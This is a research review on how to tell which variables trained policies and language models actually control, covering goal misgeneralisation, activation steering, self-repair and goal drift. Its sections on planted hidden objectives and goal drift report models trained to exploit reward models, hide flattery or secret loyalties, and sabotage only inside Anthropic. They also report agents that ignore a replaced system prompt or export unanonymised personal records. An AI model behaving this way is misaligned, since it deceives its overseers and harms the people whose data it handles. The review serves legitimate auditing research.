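| Angle of the pole | Tilt it by 2 degrees | 0.5 seconds | 7.4 degrees | 0.4 degrees |
| Position of the cart | Move the cart and pole by 0.5 metres | 5 seconds | 0.5 metres | 0.5 metres |
| Bend of the aerial | Bend it by 10 degrees | 2 seconds | 1 degree | 1 degree |

The live policy reduces the pole's deviation to about a twentieth of what it is in the replay, so the pole's angle is a strong candidate for a controlled variable. The policy does not correct the cart's position, at least within five seconds. The aerial straightens equally well in both runs, so its return is due to passive stability. An observer who watched only the live policy would have seen both the pole and the aerial recover, and might have listed both as controlled.

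The pole's result depends on when the observer measures it. An upright pole is unstable, so in the replay even a tiny tilt grows until the pole falls, and the policy looks better the longer the observer waits. Comparing the two runs at several delays is therefore safer. The simulator's random events must also be the same in both runs, or chance could cause the difference.

A difference between the live run and the replay shows that the policy reacted, but not that it controls the variable the observer measured. For instance, after the pole is tilted, the live policy drives the cart under it and so moves the cart further from its recorded path than the replay does. The observer can test the pole's angle by freezing the policy's reading of it. If the pole then falls much as it does in the replay, the policy was relying on that reading.

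Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a trained neural policy, or to have applied IRAS to one. Teichner and colleagues list no trained policy among the systems on which they tested IRAS and its extension. *Ensoul* (2023), a proposal for low-power intelligent systems, notes that Powers's test is the same for natural and artificial systems. It adds that the test identifies what a system controls during a particular task, but not everything it could control or what would make it switch.

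*A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023) studied the networks that control walking robots and included physical perturbations, but its aim was to understand the networks' internal dynamics, not to find out which variables they control. Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments that moved a policy's supposed goal to see whether the policy would follow.

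### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from a loss of capability, in which a policy gets stuck or wanders in a new environment.

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

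An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. This baseline serves the same purpose as the replay. The agents ran into the coin slightly more often than the baseline rate, so they may not have ignored it completely.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, shows that an agent's raw success rate can be misleading evidence that it seeks the coin. A standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

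Going to the end of the level could mean moving right or reaching the wall. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right.

Training also produced a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. An observer who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

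The objective of moving right has no set point, so a search for a steady quantity would miss it. The agent's position changes throughout the level, and its speed varies as it jumps and dodges. The researchers found this objective by putting the agent in situations where the possible objectives required different behaviour.

### Why a policy learns the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues describe two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training environments must be varied enough for the policy to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. The policy is more likely to learn the proxy if the proxy is easier to recognise than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback.

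Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

Training usually aims to maximize the average reward, which gives little weight to rare situations. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one of every 1,000 levels. A policy that always runs to the end then loses at most 0.1 per cent of the average reward, so training that gets within 0.1 per cent of the best possible average could produce it. But the policy may get no reward on the unusual level.

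*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies training a policy to minimise its largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the policy earns. It proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when training approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but did not always find a policy that minimised the largest expected regret.

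A proxy can also be a means to the intended goal. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were now useless.

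They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found the opposite tendency with a different set of coloured shapes. An observer therefore can't assume that policies generally respond more to one kind of feature than another.

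In the 2026 study, researchers tested 108 agents, each trained on one or two goals, with 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first over 100 runs per pair. For each agent, they scored every object so that a larger difference between two scores meant a stronger preference. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were thus fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between these objects.

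Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. The researchers built a model with a few parameters that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. An observer could use such a model to decide which candidate objectives to test first, although the model has so far been tested only in small mazes.

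### Pushing an agent in the middle of a run

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, ran several experiments in which watching an agent was not enough to explain its behaviour. In one, an agent walked up a T-shaped maze with a floor of grass or sand, then turned left or right to collect a pill. During training, agent A always found the pill on the same side for a given floor type, while agent B saw every combination of floor type and pill location.

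Both agents found the pill about 99 per cent of the time when the floor and pill matched. The researchers then varied the floor and the pill's location independently and estimated the effects from 1,000 runs.

| What the agent did | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Went to the pill when it was on the left | 54 per cent | 99.6 per cent |
| Went to the pill when it was on the right | 47 per cent | 99.6 per cent |
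| Went to the side that went with grass in training | 99.6 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Went to the side that went with sand in training | 98.7 per cent | 50 per cent |

The results show that Agent A's choice depended on the floor and that the pill's location had almost no effect. The floor was only a cue, since the agent could not change it and the experiment could reveal no preference between grass and sand.

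Another experiment is closer to Powers's test because the researchers pushed the agent itself. A tile at the start of a wide corridor showed whether the reward would be at the left or right end of the maze. The agent could see only one square around it, so it had to keep this information until it reached the junction. Agents with and without internal memory both succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time.

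The researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor. The agent with memory still reached the correct end 99.6 per cent of the time. The agent without memory succeeded in only 10.7 per cent of runs for one type of tile and 0.4 per cent for the other. It had been walking along the wall on the side of the reward, so its position indicated which end was correct. After the push, it followed the other wall to the wrong end.

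This resembles the heater knob that acted as an integrator for a network without memory. In both cases, an analyst who examined only the network would miss information stored in its surroundings. The push also shows that the memoryless agent did not control which side of the corridor it was on, although on undisturbed runs it was on the side the tile indicated about 99 per cent of the time.

Replaying the recorded moves of the agent with memory would help to interpret its success. After the push, those moves would still turn it the right way at the junction but leave it several squares short of the end. The agent reached the end, which suggests that it adjusted its moves and did not just carry out a turn it had already chosen.

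In a third experiment, the reward was behind a door, and agents needed a key if the door was closed. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent with both open and closed doors and another only with closed doors. When the door was open, the first agent took the key in 51 per cent of runs, and the second in 99.6 per cent.

The researchers also estimated how often the agents would get the reward if they did not take the key. The first agent would get it in 50 per cent of runs, about what one would expect if half the doors were open. The second agent would get it in only 33 per cent. It therefore seems to have sometimes failed to use an open door when it had no key, perhaps because it had never been in that situation during training.

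The researchers say the main difficulty is choosing the right hypotheses and experiments, and that it is unclear how to automate this. Anyone looking at the T-shaped maze could guess that the floor might matter, but a policy in a more complicated environment could be using a cue that nobody would think to change.

### Changing the target from inside

Editing a network's internal activity can also make it behave as if the goal had moved. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within the 5-by-5 region in the top right corner.

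In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy from the cheese's distance to the corner, its straight-line distance from the point of choice and the number of steps needed to reach it. The straight-line distance mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, so the network seems to have been more likely to go to cheese that looked close. An observer who tested only mazes with nearby cheese could easily have missed the network's tendency to go to the corner.

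About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids, called channels, each roughly corresponding to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues picked out 11 channels by eye because they were most active at the cheese's location. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the activity in them with activity recorded in a different maze. The network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

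The second figure is a control, since replacing activity could disrupt a network regardless of what the activity represents. The difference is good evidence that the channels influence behaviour mainly through the cheese's location. They also seem to carry other information, or the control figure would be closer to zero.

The researchers could redirect the network by raising one of the 32,768 activation values at this stage. It often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though they could not send it everywhere. They measured how readily it took the direct path to a chosen square, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

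*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* extends this work to a game with several targets. The agent had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. When the researchers removed the locks, the agent no longer needed the keys and could go straight to the gem, but it still went to the blue key first about 93 per cent of the time.

In this network's middle layers, all the targets shared the same channels, which responded to them at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every value in one layer made the agent go to the green key first in 94 per cent of trials, while subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52 per cent. The agent could still navigate the maze. The first layer had more specialised channels, including five that detected blue keys with over 90 per cent accuracy, so what an analyst finds may depend on which layer they examine.

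Such large changes may push a network into states that never occur naturally, and according to the thesis summary, they may not work through the mechanism that normally selects a target. Another experiment partly avoided this problem by setting the activity to zero, which is within the normal range, in three arms of a four-armed maze. The agent then always went to the remaining arm. Most of the results come from one network at one point in its training.

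### A language model and a useless key

The policies in these experiments learned their goals through training in the same kind of maze. A language model can be given its goal in words and still have other tendencies from its training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received each grid as text, with instructions to move to a goal square one step at a time.

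The researchers first changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating and transposing them and by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance across 300 pairs of grids. If the model had just preferred moving right, like the CoinRun agent, reflecting the grids should have changed its performance, at least if the original goals were more often on one side.

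They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. That 75 per cent covers few moves, because only about 3 per cent of all its moves were non-optimal. A random step in an open grid also has roughly an even chance of bringing the model closer to a key, so the 75 per cent should probably be compared with about 50 per cent, not zero.

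Another grid had two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, compared with about half expected from a model with no preference. Its success rate was 71.4 per cent when the grid contained the key and 75.5 per cent when it didn't, but with about 100 runs of each, this difference could easily be due to chance. To be sure that the key caused the preference, we would need to know how often the model took the same path when the key was absent.

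The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in its instructions. The other agents that collected useless keys had instead learned to do so in games where keys were necessary, and their attraction to keys was much stronger. The model usually left the key alone in grids where the researchers had removed the door, so its attraction may have been a bias in choosing between equally short routes rather than an objective.

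### Reading maps and plans

An agent that makes a bad move may be mistaken about where things are rather than pursuing a different goal. To investigate this, the researchers used probes, small networks trained to extract particular information from another network's activity. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid and was right about 70 per cent of the time. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average.

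The researchers then calculated the best moves for the map the probe had extracted. Of the model's moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right according to this map. They conclude that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion needs a stronger comparison. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so many wrong moves would look right even on an unrelated map. The proportion was also highest in fairly open grids (88.4 per cent) and lowest in mazes (37.4 per cent). Overall, the model's moves matched the best moves in the real grid more often than the best moves on the extracted map. Comparing the moves with a map extracted from a different run could show how much of the 57.9 per cent was due to chance.

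Another probe made predictions for the model's next ten moves at once. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned in text, compared with 41.5 per cent before the reasoning. For five moves in a row, its best result was 7.3 per cent, from activity recorded before the reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1 per cent of the time, but it is a weak baseline because agents often take several steps in the same direction.

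The probes show what information is present in the model, but not whether the model uses it. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had found the map, did not change the model's moves. Replacement had an effect only when applied to all layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model's answer. The evidence that the maze-solving network used its cheese channels is therefore much stronger than the evidence that GPT-OSS-20B used the map the probes found.

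### Models with planted objectives

One way to test whether a method can correctly identify a policy's unexpected objectives is to plant an objective in a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a language model about errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors.

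The model then exploited errors that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting. It is a useful test case because a single objective explains behaviours that would otherwise look unrelated. A good detector should find that objective rather than just list the behaviours. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three of them found the objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could test their methods on it.

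Testing on a single model gives little evidence about which methods work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted the behaviours using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviours, then trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

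The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used another model to write varied openings, which the hidden-behaviour model continued as plain text. Tools that examined or altered the hidden-behaviour model's internal activity helped less, and one meant to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3 per cent.

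The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted a behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, but the tool helped much less with models trained on conversations. A detector that does well on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore fail on another, and an objective that emerges on its own could be even harder to detect.

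Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal good evidence without helping the investigator. Sometimes the investigator rarely used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis from it. This also matters for the replay comparison, which can show that a policy protects a variable but leaves the investigator to work out why.

Some planted behaviours appear only in particular circumstances. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and used them in another blind auditing game. The models generally attempted sabotage only when used inside Anthropic. An observer who disturbed them in any other setting would probably have found nothing unusual.

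These models are less suitable for testing methods that look for controlled variables. Planted flattery, for instance, has no obvious set point, and nobody has established which quantity, if any, a flattering model keeps steady. A system built from known feedback loops would be a better first test. *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games* (2021) describes players for Breakout and Pong that use Powers's theory of control and need no training. Since their designers chose what each loop controls, an experimenter could check whether the replay comparison and IRAS find those variables. The next test could be a neural network trained to imitate one of these players, although the network might learn to control something slightly different.

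## Do language models correct themselves when their internal states are disturbed?

Raising one activation value in the maze-solving network was often enough to send it to a different part of the maze. Researchers can disturb a language model in a similar way with activation steering. As the model processes text, each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. To steer the model, an experimenter adds another list of numbers to the stream:

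steered activity = normal activity + α × v

where v is a direction associated with some concept, such as cookery, and α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model tends to write about that concept whatever the user asked.

A disturbance in the environment, such as an open window, changes the temperature a thermostat senses but not the thermostat itself. Steering a language model acts inside the controller, so it could alter what the system senses, what it does or its set point. If a steered model writes about cooking and never returns to the question, steering may have overpowered a control loop, or it may have changed the subject the model was aiming for.

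A language model has a way to detect the effects of steering. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and processes its earlier tokens before choosing the next, so steered text becomes input and closes a feedback loop. But within the calculation of a single token, activity flows only forward from layer to layer, so no layer receives feedback on its own output.

### Restarting in the middle of an answer

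In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recover from steering. They asked two Llama models from Meta and three Gemma models from Google 38 practical questions, and pushed each model towards an unrelated concept at every token. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In one example, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions as it answered a question about calculating probability. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

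Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again. Haiku scored each attempt from 0 to 100 on how well it answered the question and avoided the unrelated concept. The resistance rate is the share of all answers in which the steered model restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first. The researchers set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30 points, compared with 91 without steering.

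Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered answers and had a resistance rate of 3.8 per cent. The other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, had rates below 1 per cent. None of the 7,892 answers produced without steering contained a restart. Directions derived from Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders.

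The restarts are clearly a response to steering, but the resistance rate is weaker evidence that the model recovers. Only about half of the restarts improved the score, which is roughly what chance would produce if the two attempts were equally good on average. Restarting can also be a verbal habit. When McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the proportion of restarts that helped did not rise.

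However, the rate leaves out any recovery the model doesn't announce. Setting the strength by the score also hides silent resistance, because a model that resisted well would receive a stronger disturbance. The researchers tried a broader judge that looked for gradual recovery, but they couldn't rely on it because people disagreed with it too often.

To find features involved in restarting, researchers compared the model's activity on answers paired with their own questions and on answers shuffled among the questions. They chose 26 features and set them to zero during steering. Restarts fell from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, and the resistance rate fell from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Removing random features with similar activity caused no such fall. On 20 new questions the rate fell from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, but that was only a change from 12 answers to 9. The features probably contribute to restarting,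 but most restarts still happened without them. They aren't a simple detector of off-topic text, since only about half were clearly more active on mismatched answers.

### How much the written text explains

A model could restart because it detects the steering or because it reads what it has just written. To test these two explanations separately, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and gave them to the unsteered model as the start of its own answer. It corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those corrections improved the answer. With steering on throughout, the model restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of answers to the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

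Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even if nothing monitors the network's internal state. The figure with steering is probably somewhat low, because the researchers needed long off-topic passages and so excluded questions on which the model had corrected itself early.

After the model restarts, its new text might also be enough to keep it on topic. The researchers tested this with 447 episodes of resistance. They gave the steered model an on-topic opening, written without steering and the same length as the text that had followed the real correction. They then scored how relevant the continuation was.

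| Text written under steering | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Continuation of a supplied on-topic opening | 30.4 |
| Text after the model's own correction | 54.5 |

The supplied opening accounts for a little under half of the improvement. To explain the rest, McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction may provide better context than an ordinary opening, or that the act of correcting may engage other mechanisms in the network. Selection could also explain part of it, because their definition of resistance includes only corrections that raised the score. The last row therefore probably contains only successes, while the second row includes continuations whether or not they succeeded. Rerunning each episode from just after the correction, with new random choices, would give a fairer comparison.

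A model that can detect steering may not resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when they had been steered. The best model detected 95.5 per cent of injections of concepts it hadn't met in training, with no false alarms. The researchers then steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions. These models gave the wrong answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than their original versions did. Part of the increase arose because the original models often wrote gibberish under strong steering, which did not count as the intended wrong answer. Still, none of the trained models resisted steering better than its original version.

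### Topic, coherence or task

Off-topic text in these experiments strays from the subject of the question, fits badly with the text before it and fails to do what the user asked. A model that restarts its answer could therefore be controlling topic, coherence or compliance with the request. Powers's test requires disturbances that affect only one of these, and an experimenter could create them by choosing the instruction and the steering direction together.

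| Instruction | Steering towards | What steering disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to make coffee without giving any quantities | Measurements | The task |
| Start with coffee, and change the subject smoothly whenever you like | Sailing | The topic |
| Write sentences about coffee that need not fit together | Contradictions | Coherence |

A model that controls only its assigned task should correct itself in the first row but not in the others. A model that controls the topic should return to coffee in the second row, even though the instruction allows it to change topic.

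The experimenter should count quantities, changes of subject and contradictions directly, with and without steering, to capture corrections the model makes without mentioning them. To test whether the model relies on its written text, they could replace off-topic words with on-topic ones as it writes, with the steering still on. If the corrections stop, the model was probably using the text to detect that it had gone off topic.

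Restarts are so rare that distinguishing a rate of 3.8 per cent from half that rate would take about 1,200 answers per condition. McKenzie and colleagues raised Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent by telling it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. But that instruction would spoil this comparison because it makes staying on topic part of the task.

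### Compensation without a feedback loop

Networks can also compensate for damage while computing a single token, before they read any of their own output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, from a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual sentences. Later layers changed their output, and when the removed layer was near the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost support for the model's preferred next token. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network, so practice with missing parts could not explain the result.

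Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after removing single attention heads, the units of an attention layer. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. This self-repair was usually partial, varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

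Normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size, possibly accounted for 30 per cent of the recovery after an attention head was removed. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by the new size makes the remaining contributions larger, without any part of the network having to detect the loss.

Some attention heads seem to act as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone hardly identified the backups, which outranked other heads only 60 per cent of the time. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed raised this to 94 per cent.

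A part that waits in reserve and switches on after a failure might look purposeful. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a simpler explanation by weakening a signal gradually. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, a verdict that depends heavily on one or two neurons in each model. They varied the signal in those neurons, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the correct verdict. For 68 of the 81 parts they tested, the contribution followed an approximately straight line:

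contribution = a + γλ

Suppose a is 1 and γ is −2. The part normally lowers the score by 1, but raises it by 1 when the signal is gone. It appears to compensate for the loss, although it followed the same rule throughout. Of the 68 parts, 52 had a negative slope like this one. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the passive release of an opposition already present in the intact network. In a second task, in which GPT-2 Small identifies the indirect object of a sentence, seven of the ten testable attention heads followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. Neither task involves longer writing, which might work differently.

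A straight-line response doesn't rule out control, since a proportional controller's output also changes in a straight line with the variable it senses. The stronger argument against control is that these parts come after the signal and can't affect it. Like the incoherent feed-forward loop, they respond to an input without sensing the result. If one of two springs under a shelf breaks, the other pushes harder, though neither senses the shelf's height. This is passive stability, and redundant parts of a network can produce it without steering toward a particular value.

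### Assigned goals under pressure

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) set a goal of either maximising profits or minimising emissions. The agents then received news articles and emails promoting the other goal, but no instruction to adopt it. In a harder version, the agents first had to pursue the other goal temporarily and then return to the assigned one. All four models drifted to some extent, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

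Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, using the score

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money serving the goal − money serving the other goal) ÷ total budget

An agent with 80 per cent of its budget in the right stocks and 20 per cent in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Under pressure for 30 steps, the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored close to zero.

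That doesn't show that the agents were correcting anything, because an agent under pressure can keep to its goal by repeating its earlier choices, as Arike and colleagues point out. Menon and colleagues therefore also had agents take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from the goal for 30 steps, so that repeating earlier choices would continue the drift.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did continue it. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it within ten steps. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, nearly all the models recovered, so recovery depends heavily on the setting.

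In another experiment, the researchers replaced the system prompt with one that gave the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing the original goal. They may have been staying consistent with their own earlier behaviour rather than pursuing whatever goal the system prompt assigned.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that a restoring force limits drift in conversations. At each turn, they measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token diverged from those of GPT-4.1, then fitted

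change by the next turn = a + b × current divergence

In one task, the slope b was −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B, and a negative value was interpreted as a restoring force. But independent random variation around a fixed average would give a slope of −1 without any correction. For example, the die roll after a 6 is on average 2.5 lower, even though the rolls are independent. Reminding models of the goal reduced their average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent in simulated customer conversations, but this doesn't show that they correct themselves without reminders.

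Experimenters can also reveal preferences that nobody assigned in the conversation by applying pressure in opposite directions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a rule and 12 programming requests, with comments in the code that opposed the rule. When the rule favoured efficiency over security checks and the comments supported security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in all ten runs by the ninth request. It rarely broke the opposite rule, which favoured security checks, when the comments supported efficiency.

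GPT-5 mini therefore seems harder to move away from security than from efficiency, although the comments on the two sides differed and may not have been equally persuasive. Grok Code Fast 1 behaved differently. Its rule required it to make user records anonymous, but under pressure from comments about the value of complete data, it sometimes exported the records with personal details intact.

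## When is a steady variable not an objective?

Most of the tests described so far look for a variable that stays steadier than expected. Such a test can pick out a variable that isn't the system's objective, or miss one that is.

### Side effects and means

A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees also steadies the air pressure inside a sealed jar on the shelf, because the pressure depends on the temperature. Opening a window in winter hardly changes either, so the pressure would seem to pass Powers's test. If the observer wraps a warm cloth around the jar, its pressure rises and the heater doesn't correct it. But the observer would have to suspect that the pressure depends on something else before thinking to try this.

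A means is harder to rule out, because the system does control it. The delivery robot keeps its battery charged and would resist anything that drained it. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem on pseudo-terminal goals implies that a means can score at least as high as the end it serves. An observer can make the means unnecessary, for instance by powering the robot through a cable, and see whether it still visits the charging point. If it stops, charging was only a means. If it keeps visiting, the result is less clear, because the robot may not have detected that the cable supplies power. Training can also lead a policy to pursue a means even when it no longer serves the end, as with the agents that kept collecting keys they no longer needed.

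A variable may also stay steady without being controlled, either because it is conserved or because passive physical effects return it to its usual value after a disturbance. Researchers have argued for decades over how much of the steadiness of body weight has a passive cause.

### The dispute over body weight

*Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues, 2011) estimates that an average 45-year-old man in western Europe uses 5,180 megajoules (MJ) of energy a year and gains half a kilogram. The added fat holds about 14 MJ, so his intake exceeds his expenditure by only 0.27 per cent. People who overeat or diet for a while also tend to return to roughly their earlier weight.

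The set point model explains this steadiness as control. In 1953 Kennedy suggested that fat produces a signal, which the brain compares with a target. The discovery in 1994 of leptin, a hormone that fat cells produce, supported the idea. The brain has receptors for leptin, and people whose leptin gene doesn't work are extremely hungry and obese.

The settling point model explains the same return without a target. Speakman and colleagues compare body fat to the water in a lake. Rain fills the lake, and the deeper the water, the faster it flows out, so the level settles where outflow equals rainfall. In the same way, if a person who weighs 70 kg and eats and uses 12 MJ a day goes on a diet of 9 MJ, they lose weight. A smaller body uses less energy, so the loss stops once expenditure has also fallen to 9 MJ. When the person goes back to eating 12 MJ, they gain weight until they use 12 MJ a day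 again, at 70 kg. Speakman and colleagues note that an outside observer could mistake this for the defence of a set point.

In fact, both explanations can lead to the same equation. Suppose a person's weight W, in kilograms, changes each day by

0.01 × (70 − W)

This looks like a correction towards a set point of 70 kg. Multiplying it out gives

0.7 − 0.01W

which looks like a constant daily gain from food and a loss that grows with weight. Either way, someone who has dieted down to 60 kg regains about 6.3 kg in the first 100 days. No record of weight alone could tell the two apart.

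A record of eating can help show whether body weight is an objective or merely steady. In the passive model, people who finish a diet eat as they did before it. In the Minnesota Experiment, published in 1950, volunteers on a very low-calorie diet lost a quarter of their body weight. Their weight levelled off, as the passive model predicts, but after the diet they regained it so quickly that they appear to have been overeating. According to *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain*, animals overfed through a tube voluntarily eat less, and continue to do so after the tube feeding ends, until their weight returns to normal. Two overfed rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days.

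A study of people with type 2 diabetes came close to Powers's test. For a year, the patients took a drug that makes the body excrete glucose, so they lost energy without noticing. In a model fitted to their weight, appetite rose by about 95 kilocalories a day for each kilogram lost. *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau after Calorie Restriction, GLP-1 Receptor Agonism* uses the same figure. *Central Responses to SGLT2 Inhibition* cautions that the researchers inferred how much the patients ate and did not measure it.

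These results are good evidence that body weight, or something closely tied to it, affects appetite. They don't establish a set point. Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, explains that the settling point Wirtshafter and Davis described in 1977 already included feedback on eating, unlike the lake. If the appeal of food drives eating with strength s, and each kilogram of body weight restrains it with strength h, weight settles at

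s ÷ h

In this model, food that is 10 per cent more appealing raises the settled weight by 10 per cent. Wirtshafter and Davis argued that the model explained the data with fewer assumptions, and that only finding a set point in the brain would justify adding one to the model. Geary reports that forty years later nobody had found one, and lists Speakman and colleagues among those who have misunderstood this kind of settling point.

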